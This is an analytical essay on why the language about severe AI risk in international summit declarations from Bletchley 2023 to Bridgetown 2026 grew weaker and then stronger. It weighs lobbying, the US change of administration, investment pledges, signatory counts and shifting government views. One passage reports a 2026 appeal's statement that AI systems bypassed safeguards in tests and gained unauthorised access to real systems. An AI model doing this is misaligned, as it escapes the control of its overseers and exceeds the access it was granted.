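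A more careful version of the argument is that companies succeed when they have a sympathetic government to work through, as they did in Washington from January 2025. Bridgetown doesn't count against this version, because the American government did not have to approve the text. This version may be right, but American pressure without any lobbying would have led to nearly the same sequence of texts, so comparing summits cannot show which explanation is correct.

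### Did the change of government in Washington matter most?

The change of US administration fits the dates better than any other explanation. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and both main Seoul texts. Under President Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement, reportedly in part because it would not accept any mention of existential risk, and then signed a New Delhi text that did not mention risk at all.

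The French organisers had started moving away from catastrophic risk before Trump took office on 20 January 2025. They had chosen their working groups by the summer of 2024, several months before the American election. By 30 January, ten days into the new administration, the draft declaration already had the short safety paragraph that governments later adopted. American diplomats could have had it shortened in those ten days, but they would have had to work quickly, and the French had their own reasons to keep it short.

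American policy on regulating AI had not softened when safety returned to international texts. Jamaica Gleaner's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) described the White House's position in October 2026 as still "don't do it", and found the country further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal came out despite that position.

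The United States therefore cannot decide what other governments say about risk, but hosts may still avoid the subject when they badly want an American signature. India wanted one, while Norway and Finland published without it. The Paris summit fits this explanation less well, because France lost the American signature and still did not restore thresholds. But the EU's member states had already approved the text by the time the refusal was certain.

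### Did hosts trade safety for investment?

A host that wants AI companies to build data centres has a reason not to alarm them. If this explains the changes, the hosts that announced the most investment should have produced the mildest texts, and at first sight they did. France announced more than €109 billion in Paris. In New Delhi, India's IT minister said the country had secured over $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX. Nobody announced comparable sums at Bletchley or Seoul.

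These totals are promises, which companies and funds may spread over many years or never fulfil. Investors negotiate such projects for months and care about electricity, land, taxes and chip supply. A fund seems unlikely to withdraw from a French data centre over a paragraph on risk thresholds in a non-binding statement. But a host might still fear this, and that fear would be enough to make it change a draft.

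The first two hosts also wanted investment. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Donelan told guests at Google DeepMind that the greatest risk was missing AI's opportunities. South Korea had Samsung and Naver to promote, but still co-hosted the meeting at which ministers discussed dangerous models in the most detail.

France is the clearest counterexample. In February 2025, Macron's government presented a statement with almost nothing on dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, when he was still president and France still wanted investment, he brought governments and companies together to promise tests for those capabilities. Wanting investment also doesn't always lead a host to play down danger. In Bridgetown, the organisers presented investment in poorer countries as a way of making AI safer.

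### Did the texts weaken because more governments signed?

As with company pledges, a declaration can only be as strong as its least willing signatory will accept. The more governments a host invites, the more likely one of them is to object to any given sentence, so one would expect declarations with more signatories to be milder.

The totals follow that pattern closely. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement each had just under 30 signatories at first, and the Paris statement had about 60. The New Delhi Declaration had 88 when India released it (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*), and more joined later. The stronger texts of autumn 2026 had far fewer: 32 countries and the Commission for the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and 18 heads of state and government for the Paris Call.

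Who signs a declaration matters more than how many sign. The Bletchley signatories already included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, about as wide a range of interests as a summit is likely to assemble, and all accepted a warning of catastrophic harm. Adding 30 smaller countries would weaken that warning only if some objected, and there is no public sign that any did.

Causation may also run the other way, with the weak language helping to produce the long list of signatories. Hosts write the text before they know how many governments will endorse it, and a mild text attracts signatures. India fixed its wording by 10 February 2026 and was still collecting names more than a week later. The two explanations would both apply if Indian officials drafted the text to attract many signatories.

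### Did governments change their minds about the danger?

Governments may simply have written what they believed. If so, their language about risk should get stronger after alarming events and expert warnings, and weaker when officials are reassured.

The stronger texts do follow such events. The release of ChatGPT and the public warnings of spring 2023 came before Bletchley. In September 2026 the Norwegian and Finnish signatories wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Days before the appeal came out, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was already telephoning other governments in response to warnings from company staff, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies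 had said they were losing control of their products.

This is better evidence than most claims about motive have, because a named head of government gave his reason at the time. It also complicates the idea of industry influence, because employees of an AI company seem to have helped bring about a demand for mandatory testing. As far as is known, they didn't ask for any wording, and there is no clear sign that they spoke for their employer.

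This explanation does not fit the period between Seoul and Paris. Nothing reassuring happened in those nine months. Models improved, and in January 2025 scientists published the full international report on AI safety, after ministers in Seoul had noted the interim version. Yet governments wrote less about risk in Paris. Anne Bouverot, the French organiser, considered the catastrophic risks "science fiction", but she represented only one government, and others had sounded worried in Seoul.

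The European Commission's signatures suggest how much a declaration's content depends on who drafts it. The Commission endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, and in September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the call for mandatory testing. The Commission's representative in New Delhi had already said that safety could not be ignored, so the Commission may have held much the same view in both months and signed the text it was offered each time. Alternatively, von der Leyen may have become more worried between February and September.

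### Why so few summits cannot isolate a cause

To isolate one cause, a researcher would need two summits that were alike in everything else. No such pair exists.

| Meeting | US president | Investment total announced | Governments and organisations behind the text | Role of companies | Language on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Biden | None comparable | 29 | Guests | Strong |
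| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Biden | None comparable | 28 | Signed a separate pledge | Strong |
| Paris, February 2025 | Trump | Over €109 billion | About 60 | Guests and working group members | Almost none |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Trump | Over $250 billion | 88, later 92 | Signed a separate pledge | None |
| Paris, November 2026 | Trump | None known | 18 | Signed the text itself | Strong |
| Bridgetown, 2026 | Trump | None known | No list published | Participants | Strong |

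Between the Seoul and Paris summits, the American president changed, the host announced a large investment total, and the number of signatories doubled. Comparing the two declarations can show at most the combined effect of all three.

A simple model makes the difficulty exact. Let y be the strength of a text's language on risk, and let x₁ to x₅ measure the five possible causes at that summit:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + b₅x₅

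Each b is the effect of one cause, and b₀ is the starting level. The model therefore has six unknowns but only five equations, one for each of the four numbered summits and one for Bridgetown. If these equations have any solution, they have infinitely many. One solution could give lobbying most of the weight and another none, and both would fit every summit perfectly. The model also assumes that the effects add up, which they would not if lobbying worked only through a sympathetic government.

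Including the autumn texts would add cases to compare but little independent evidence, because drafters read and build on one another's work. Gill cited both the Norwegian and Finnish appeal and the French one as momentum for Bridgetown, so the three are closer to a single event than to three separate ones.

The declarations are also hard to compare because the meetings had different subjects. Britain called its event the AI Safety Summit, France chose the word "Action", India chose "Impact", and the UN and Barbados went back to "Safety". Much of the apparent change in the declarations therefore came from what each host had decided to discuss, often many months before drafting began. Comparing the final texts cannot show who persuaded the hosts to make those choices.

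The next summit, in Switzerland, will add one more case. If the Swiss obtained a text with risk thresholds and an American signature while Trump was still president, the change of government in 2025 would look much less important than it does now. A text with thresholds that the United States refused to sign would fit nearly all the explanations equally well.
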